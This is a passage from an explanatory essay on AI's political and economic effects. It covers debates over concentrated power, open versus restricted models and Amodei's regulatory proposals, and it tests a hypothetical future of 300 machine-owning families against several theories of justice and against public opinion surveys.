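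Pensioners are a good reason to doubt that people lose political power when their work is no longer needed. They do little paid work and rarely riot, yet governments in rich countries spend heavily on them because they vote. Votes might be enough to protect everyone else too. But pensioners have working children who expect the same treatment later, and they won their benefits in societies that needed labour. No large country has tested whether voting still gives people influence when hardly anyone's work is needed.

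If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, that test is decades away, because workers would keep most of their leverage while machines replaced some of their tasks. But a government can weaken the check that its own staff provide without automating the whole economy. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that soldiers and civil servants have their own values, which often differ from the president's. It proposes giving Congress a say over major government AI systems, much as the Senate approves senior officials.

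### Why machines may not obey so neatly

Some people would welcome officials who never resist. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in 2025 that managers would be able to have millions of agents carry out an order at once. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that this view misunderstands both AI and government.

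Farrell and Shalizi call AI a social technology because, like markets and bureaucracies, it reorganises relations between people. These systems make a complicated world manageable by simplifying it. A price reduces everything about a product to one number, and a census sorts millions of people into a few categories. Every simplification omits something, and the omission can determine who gains. In nineteenth-century Chicago, buyers and sellers sorted grain into standard grades. Grain-elevator owners could mix good and bad grain so that the mixture just qualified for a better grade, and they kept the profit. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect people whom AI systems classify badly to have the same difficulty.

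Farrell and Shalizi are less sure that AI will strengthen those at the top. Officials constantly have to choose between conflicting goals, such as helping unemployed people quickly and stimulating the economy, and no program can calculate the correct balance. Subordinates also adapt. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by economic statistics, and some officials falsified the numbers. If the leaders switch to reports written by AI, officials can slant the documents the AI reads. In dictatorships, people who are afraid to protest also don't produce the data that would help an AI system predict unrest. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than either their critics or their supporters expect.

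This argument is convincing about tax offices and planning ministries. It is less reassuring about the use of force, because firing on a crowd with a drone requires no understanding of national economic policy.

Farrell and Shalizi treat AI as the latest stage of a long industrial revolution, so in one sense they find it even less exceptional than Narayanan and Kapoor do. But in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), Farrell complains that Narayanan and Kapoor have few specific arguments about AI's social and political consequences. He also differs from them in attributing the slow spread of new technologies partly to fights over which changes should happen and who should benefit. A delay of 40 years may therefore come from political struggle as well as from the time engineers need to redesign factories.

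The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, focuses even more on power. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that AI strengthens a few large companies whether or not it works well. An employer can use an unreliable program to reject job applicants, and the applicants can't refuse to take part or easily challenge the result. The institute therefore thinks we should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, not only whether ChatGPT is useful.

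The report said that no profitable uses of AI existed or were on the horizon, but by 2026 Anthropic was close to breaking even. Its claim that AI's benefits go to companies, and not to workers or the public, also conflicts with estimates that users keep most of the value of chatbots. But the rejected applicant's complaint doesn't depend on whether AI is profitable, and she can benefit from using a chatbot while having no say over a system that decides whether she gets a job.

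### Restrict AI or spread it?

Narayanan told policymakers in slides for the World Bank to "worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". He and Kapoor think many defences against superintelligence would make unchecked power worse. They especially criticise nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands, for example by requiring licences or banning open-weight models. Nonproliferation reduces competition and leaves many products dependent on the same few models, so one flaw can endanger all of them. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

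Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For biological attacks, this means checking orders for synthetic DNA and controlling dangerous materials, regardless of who designed the weapon. For cyberattacks, it means giving hospitals and schools AI tools to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. Resilience also includes a free press and fair labour markets, because the threats that worry them most come from people using AI against other people.

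The opposing argument is that wide access puts AI in the hands of more people who would use it to kill. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if AI made it easy. There would probably be no such person among 10,000 trusted employees with access to a model, but there would be about a hundred among 100 million people who could download it. Developers can't recall a downloaded model, and users can remove its safeguards. Killers would still need materials and practical skill, so there would be far fewer attacks than that, but even one biological attack could be catastrophic.

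In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for the slow organisational change that delays AI's economic effects. Slow diffusion therefore doesn't protect against misuse. They rely instead on the claim that defenders can gain at least as much from AI as attackers do. This has often been true of software, where the owner of a program can search it for flaws and fix them. It's less clear for diseases, because distributing a new vaccine takes much longer than a virus takes to spread.

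They also doubt that restrictions on AI could last. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but many people know how to build AI models, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep powerful AI scarce, a government would eventually have to control what researchers publish and which models people download. The United States tried something similar in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later relaxed these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

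A few months could still help defenders who used them well, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept modest measures to gain time. The weakness in their plan is that it requires governments to do a great deal. Building resilience takes money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies almost alone. They admit that the American government is bad at building resilience and has done little of it so far.

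Wide access also spreads abilities more evenly than it spreads power. Even if every citizen can use a free AI model to write to Congress, a company that can afford 10,000 agents may still drown them out. If AI becomes superintelligent, open models could also make it harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor call the conflict between the two kinds of protection "inescapable". They want governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course.

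### Amodei's proposals and regulatory capture

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a possible American law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and slower development at the frontier. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

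David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. Sacks argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies that build many small custom models can't. For example, a $5 million audit would take 0.01% of a company's revenue if it earns $50 billion, and half if it earns $10 million.

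Fixed costs can make a market more concentrated. After the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers within a week, and that the market for those suppliers' services became 17% more concentrated. Websites mostly dropped smaller suppliers, so Google's relative position improved. The number of suppliers websites used recovered by the end of the year, which suggests at least part of the effect was temporary.

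A law can exempt small companies. California's 2025 AI safety law, for example, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This answers much of Sacks's objection, but safety advocates worry about the models it leaves out, because people can download small models and remove most of their guardrails. A law that covers more small models protects better against this risk, but it also strengthens Sacks's argument.

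In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported regulation even when this brought charges of regulatory capture. But even a sincere proposal can entrench the company that makes it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also objects, but from the opposite side to Sacks. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and asks why the industry should police itself.

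The speed limits' effect on competition would depend on whom they covered. If they applied only to the leading developers, a rival three months behind could use a 90-day wait to catch up, and Anthropic would lose much of its advantage. If everyone had to wait, the leaders would stay ahead. If the limits were voluntary, rivals who agreed to slow down together can look much like a cartel. A law passed by Congress would at least give people outside the industry a say. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks such a law could become more likely when Democrats take over in January, though the White House may resist.

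The two sides disagree less about Amodei's list than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency and auditing, and Narayanan thinks it sensible to regulate AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. Their strongest objection would be to the government's power to block training and releases. They cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a worrying example of state control over AI. A government that could also stop a company's next model would have a much stronger way to punish it for refusing a request. Congress could require officials to publish their reasons and let a court review them, though a long court case would defeat the purpose of blocking a model that was about to cause a disaster.

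## Why one outcome looks utopian to some and dystopian to others

Two people can agree about how much money AI companies make and how much political influence they buy, and still disagree about whether the result is acceptable. They may have different moral standards, picture different futures, or expect to hold different positions in the same future. One way to tell these reasons apart is to describe a single outcome in detail and have everyone judge it.

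### The outcome

In a hypothetical rich country some decades from now, machines have made serious disease rare. Every adult receives $80,000 a year, compared with a median income of $40,000 today, and prices have not changed. Few people need to work. Three hundred families own nearly all the machines, and their companies pay everyone's income by custom, though no law requires them to continue. Elections are free and every adult has one vote, but the families fund almost all the candidates and parties.

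Not everyone would gain, even in money terms. A lawyer who earns $150,000 today would lose nearly half her income, though she would no longer need her job and would be less likely to die of cancer.

### Welfare, and having enough

Utilitarians judge an outcome by the total welfare of everyone in it. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that one person's good counts for no more than anyone else's. By this standard the outcome is far better than the present, because most people are healthier and much richer.

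It still isn't the best possible outcome. Suppose welfare rises with the percentage change in income, as surveys of life satisfaction suggest. If an owner who makes $1 billion a year gave up 8%, that $80 million could double the incomes of 1,000 other people, and each of them would gain about eight times as much welfare as the owner lost. A utilitarian would want the transfer unless it shrank the economy enough to cancel the gain.

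The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought such gaps didn't matter in themselves. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), he argued that what matters is "not that everyone should have the same but that each should have enough". Suppose ten people each need five doses of a medicine to survive, but there are only 40 doses. If the doses are shared equally, all ten people will die, but eight could survive if they get five doses each.

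Frankfurt thought people have enough money when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with no more than they have. This is a higher standard than having barely enough to live on. An income of $80,000 probably meets it for most people, though perhaps not for someone who needs constant care. In *On Inequality* (2015), Frankfurt accepted that rich people may use their money to gain improper political influence. He wanted societies to prevent that influence, though he didn't object to the inequality itself.

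### The gap itself

Some egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. They would object to the 300 fortunes even if nobody envied the owners. The best-known argument against this view is the levelling-down objection, which Derek Parfit named in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). If a flood destroyed the families' fortunes and made no difference to anyone else, these egalitarians would have to say that it had made the world better in one way, although it had helped nobody.

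Parfit contrasted this kind of egalitarianism with what he called the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Someone who holds this view would support moving money from an owner to a poorer person but has no reason to welcome the flood.

Larry Temkin, an egalitarian, accepts that the flood would make things better in one way, though he would still consider it a disaster overall. He argues that an outcome can be better in some respect without being better for anyone. For example, many people think it is bad when the wicked prosper and the good suffer, even if changing this would benefit no one.

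The levelling-down objection is less damaging here than usual, because these families spend their money on politics. If a flood ruined them, other citizens would benefit by having more say. To test whether the gap is bad in itself, we have to imagine the families on a distant island with no influence over anyone.

### How the families got the machines

Robert Nozick would have refused to judge the outcome from this description, because it leaves out how the families came to own the machines. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly or received from its owners through voluntary exchange or gift. He imagined a million basketball fans each paying an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain ends up $250,000 richer, and Nozick thought nobody could complain, since every fan chose to pay.

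Nozick argued that people may take things nobody owns only if this doesn't leave others worse off. Nobody may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. But a researcher who invents a drug and sells it only on his own terms leaves others no worse off than if he had never invented it. The families are like the researcher if they merely built machines that cure disease, but like the waterhole's owner if they have bought up the land and energy everyone else needs.

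Developers also trained their models on other people's work. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked whether companies should be able to train on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Of 212 members of the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour. Of 76 AI researchers and developers, 64% were against and 31% in favour. The participants, recruited through mailing lists and social media, were mostly European and don't represent either group as a whole. If such training was theft, Nozick's theory would require compensation. He allowed that past injustices might be great enough to temporarily justify a more active state than he otherwise accepted.

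### Equal citizens and kind masters

Elizabeth Anderson thinks many egalitarians have focused too much on how much each person has. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she argues that the aim should be to end oppression and let people live together as equals. Everyone needs enough to take part as an equal in work, social life and politics. Above that level, differences in income don't trouble her much unless rich people can easily turn money into higher status or influence over elections. She would therefore object to the outcome mainly because the families fund politics.

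Philip Pettit would object even if the families never interfered with anyone. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to answer for it. By this definition, a slave is unfree even if the master is kind. *Just Freedom* (2014) gives the example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband lets her do nearly anything she likes. In Pettit's view, she isn't free because she still depends on his permission.

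People who live on the families' $80,000 are in much the same position as Nora. They have a reason to flatter the families and avoid criticising them, even if the payments have never stopped. A government can also stop paying pensions, but Pettit argues that a law doesn't dominate people if they share equally in controlling it. Citizens don't have equal control when 300 families fund the candidates.

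### Is a life without work a loss?

In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list four things besides pay that people get from work: excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. The outcome threatens social contribution most. A former nurse could master the violin and join an orchestra, but if machines do everything useful better than she can, she may never again do something that strangers need.

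Narayanan argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* that human understanding is part of the purpose of science. Someone who agrees could welcome the end of a disease and still feel that something was missing if no person understood the cure.

Others see freedom from work as one of the best things about the outcome. John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) argues that work is bad for most people and getting worse, and that they could find meaning in games and other activities they choose for their own sake.

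The evidence on whether people live well without jobs is mixed. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that people in the Austrian village of Marienthal borrowed fewer library books after its textile mill closed around 1930, although they had more time to read. But the villagers had also become poor. Swedish lottery winners are a better comparison because they had money. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found in 2020 that large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives for over a decade. However, related research found that winners worked only modestly less, so most still had the other benefits of a job.

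### Changing one feature at a time

In the table, "good" means that someone who judged only by that standard would accept the outcome. Each column changes one feature and keeps the others the same. The row for fair acquisition assumes that the families got their machines honestly, and the row for the value of work assumes that Danaher is wrong.

| Standard | As described | Income is a legal right | Everyone owns a share of the machines | Most people have useful work |
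|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Enough for everyone | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Equality | Bad | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Fair acquisition | Good | Bad | Bad if the state forces it | Good |
| Equal standing | Bad | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Freedom from arbitrary power | Bad | Less bad | Good | Less bad |
| Value of work | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good |

Pettit and Nozick would react differently if the income became a legal right. Pettit would welcome the change, because people could go to court if the families stopped paying. He still wouldn't be satisfied, since politicians who depend on the families could repeal the law. Nozick had no objection to a gift, but he would object to a law that forced honest owners to pay.

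Spreading ownership changes the most verdicts. It removes the gap, and with it the money the families use to control politics and their power to cut off everyone's income. The idea is also popular. In a survey reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69% supported forcing AI companies to give half their stock to a public wealth fund. Pettit would still ask who controlled the fund, because a government that could withhold people's dividends might dominate them as the families did.

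If most people have useful work, they can threaten to strike, which gives them some protection against the families. But they also have bosses again, and Anderson has written at length about the power American employers have over their staff.

Paying for politics with public money would address much of Anderson's objection without reducing the families' wealth. Many people seem to share her concern. In a Pew Research Center survey of 36 countries, most people saw the link between wealth and politics as a cause of economic inequality.

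### Thompson on inequality amid abundance

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied in January 2026 to Trammell and Patel's argument that full automation would leave nearly all wealth with whoever was richest at the start. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he asked whether it would matter who owned the robots if the robots met everyone's material desires.

Thompson thinks people care less about how much they have than about how they compare with others. He grew up in a small town in Wisconsin, and his first flight, at about ten, gave him a sense of status because many of his friends had never flown. Now anyone can open Instagram and see strangers on private jets. He thinks technology has made people much richer but also made them feel poorer, because they compare themselves with far more people.

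He then argues against Trammell and Patel from human nature. If people will still be jealous in a world of abundance, he says, they will also still want other people. They will prefer human lovers, podcasters and artists to robots, so some work will have value simply because a person does it. He points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later, and that nobody could have imagined most of the jobs that replaced farming. He also hopes cheaper labour will bring back beautiful buildings, since people built cathedrals when they could afford thousands of years of labour.

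This is a reasonable answer to someone who minds only the gap or the loss of work. It doesn't answer Anderson or Pettit, whose objection doesn't rest on jealousy. A woman may be delighted with her house and $80,000 and still object that 300 families choose which candidates she can vote for. Work that depends on a human touch might not give people equal standing either, because if only those families have much money to spare, the best-paid jobs may consist of entertaining them.

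Like Mowshowitz, Thompson questions whether human control and today's property laws would survive such capable AI. This is an objection to Trammell and Patel's forecast and doesn't affect whether the outcome would be good if it happened.

### Companies run by AI

In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that a future in which AI hires and fires people is "already dystopian" because of the consequences for human dignity and democratic government, whether or not the AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intended. People who worry about AI safety often imagine AI systems that own and run companies, and ask whether those systems would be aligned. Narayanan thinks people who treat this future as inevitable, and rely on alignment to make it safe, are working against safety.

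Suppose AI systems run the 300 families' companies, and everyone's health and income stay the same. Neither a utilitarian nor Frankfurt would have reason to think worse of the outcome. Pettit would ask whether people could hold the AI systems to account. If an AI manager had to follow published rules, and workers could appeal its decisions to a court, it might dominate them less than a moody human boss does.

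Narayanan's appeal to dignity seems to rule out even that manager, though he didn't say why. One possible reason is that a worker can't relate to a machine as an equal or share the responsibility of governing with it. Someone who isn't convinced by this could still agree with him about democracy, because voters would struggle to control an economy in which AI systems owned the companies and made the decisions.

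### Disagreements about the facts

Many people who call the 300-family outcome dystopian do so because they expect the families to cut the payments once nobody can make them pay. Some who call it utopian make the opposite prediction, that the families would lose interest in politics or their heirs would waste the money.

We can test whether a disagreement is about facts by supposing everyone knew that the families would pay forever. A critic who would then drop the objection was worried that the payments might stop. Pettit would keep his objection, because someone whose master is reliably generous is still dependent on him.

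The $80,000 is guaranteed only in the thought experiment. In reality, how people judge an AI future depends heavily on what they expect to happen. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported widespread pessimism across 37 countries about AI's effect on jobs and economic inequality. Someone who expects unemployment without the $80,000 has good reason to call that future dystopian by almost any standard.

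### Judging without knowing your place

People may also like or dislike an outcome because of where they expect to end up in it. Narayanan said that many people in Silicon Valley are trying to build wealth as quickly as possible before their skills become irrelevant, and mentioned a popular meme about a "permanent underclass". Thompson is optimistic, but he admits in a footnote that he encourages his daughter to pursue art while he is working hard to build up capital for her. Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, has published an essay promising "a future of unparalleled abundance". Its author may be right, but he is also more likely than most people to own some of the machines that would produce that abundance.

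In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed a way to remove this kind of bias. He asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or wealth. If each of the 300 families has five members and the country has 300 million people, the chance of belonging to one of the families is 1 in 200,000.

Suppose an AI founder calls the outcome utopian, and we ask her to judge it again as if she were equally likely to be anyone in the country. If she changes her mind, her first judgment depended on being one of the owners. If she still likes it because $80,000 and good health would satisfy her, she disagrees with Pettit about values. The same test works for a critic who expects to be poor.

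In Rawls's own version, people behind the veil know even less. They don't know what they consider a good life, so the dispute about the value of work would disappear along with the bias. They also don't know their odds of being in each position. The version with equal chances comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued in the 1950s that people in that situation would choose the society with the highest average welfare.

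Rawls expected people to be more cautious. They would secure equal basic liberties first, and then allow inequalities only if these helped the worst off as much as possible. The families' fortunes might pass that test if taxing them would shrink everyone else's income. Rawls would still object to their hold on politics, because he wanted equally able and motivated citizens to have roughly the same chance of political influence, however rich they were. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he rejected even a generous welfare state if it let a small class own nearly all productive property.

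Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tried something similar with groups of students, who had to agree on a rule for distributing income before they knew what they would earn. Most groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Hardly any chose to do as much as possible for the worst off. These students might well have accepted the 300 families' fortunes in return for the $80,000, but the experiment involved only money, so it didn't test whether they would also have given up political influence.

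### Who expects to benefit

Surveys can compare how people with different prospects view AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected a benefit, 43% expected harm, and a third were unsure. The responses date from 2024, and the expert figures represent only the experts who replied.

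McClain and colleagues also asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years. 56% of experts expected a positive effect, compared with 17% of the public. The experts were more confident about their own future than about their country's. Practitioners in Loakman and Lin's smaller survey were much more pessimistic, and 51% expected AI to have a negative effect on society in the long run, compared with 77% of the public. Many of these practitioners have well-paid jobs in AI, so their pessimism probably doesn't come from fear of losing out themselves.

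Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) provides the clearest comparison of rich and poor. The online survey, conducted in October 2025, asked about 1,000 people in each of five countries whether generative AI was more likely to mean that "people like me will be left behind" or that they would gain real advantages. The table shows the percentage who expected to be left behind.

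| Country | Poorest quarter | Middle half | Richest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 71% | 60% | 38% |
| United States | 65% | 50% | 47% |
| Germany | 59% | 50% | 40% |
| China | 36% | 25% | 21% |
| Brazil | 33% | 35% | 22% |

Because respondents had to pick one of the two, the figures include people who expected little effect either way. Poor people were more pessimistic than rich people in all five countries, but rich Americans were more pessimistic than poor Chinese people, so income explains only part of what people expect from AI. Ipsos (2026) similarly found that people with higher incomes were the most positive about AI, yet more than a third of people at every income level worried that it would replace their job within five years.

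American workers are especially doubtful that they will share in the gains. In *AI at Work* (2026), a survey that the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative conducted with Ipsos, 51% thought the benefits of widespread AI use at work would go only or mostly to owners and executives, while 6% thought most or all would go to workers. One in ten workers earning less than $50,000 expected AI to replace their job, twice the rate among high earners.

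Americans are less pessimistic about AI's impact on themselves than about its impact on society. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey that asked 5,119 American adults whether AI's impact over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. For society, 40% expected a negative impact and 16% a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative impact and 23% a positive one.

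An October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults found a similar difference, with 57% considering AI bad for society and 49% considering it bad for them personally (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). At least some Americans must therefore think AI is bad for society but not for them, so they aren't judging it only by how it affects them. The poll also found that 54% saw a high risk of AI increasing economic inequality, with similar majorities at every income level. Rich and poor Americans seem to disagree more about what will happen to them than about whether inequality will grow.

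Question wording affects these results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with random samples. In the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offered a middle option, only 9% gave a positive answer. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm. Negative answers still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

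None of these questions shows which moral standard people use. Someone who calls AI bad for society may expect mass unemployment, or may expect everyone to live comfortably but dislike depending on a few families for it. Researchers could find out by describing one outcome in full, asking people to judge it, and then changing a single feature for half of them.

### What the ordinary-technology view can settle

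Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast makes one part of the 300-family outcome, life without work, less likely within the lifetimes of today's adults. If people outperform AI in many jobs for another 50 years, most of them will still need to work and employers will still need them. Whether life without work is a loss then becomes a much less urgent question. But the forecast doesn't make it less likely that a few hundred families will own most of the AI industry and fund most political campaigns, because that could happen while everybody else still had a job.

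The choice of standard also doesn't follow from the forecast. A utilitarian could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about the speed of diffusion and still see nothing wrong with well-run companies in which AI did the hiring and firing. Someone who expected strong AGI next year could find those companies as dystopian as Narayanan does. Narayanan's verdict depends on what he thinks people owe one another, and he could keep it even if his forecast were wrong.
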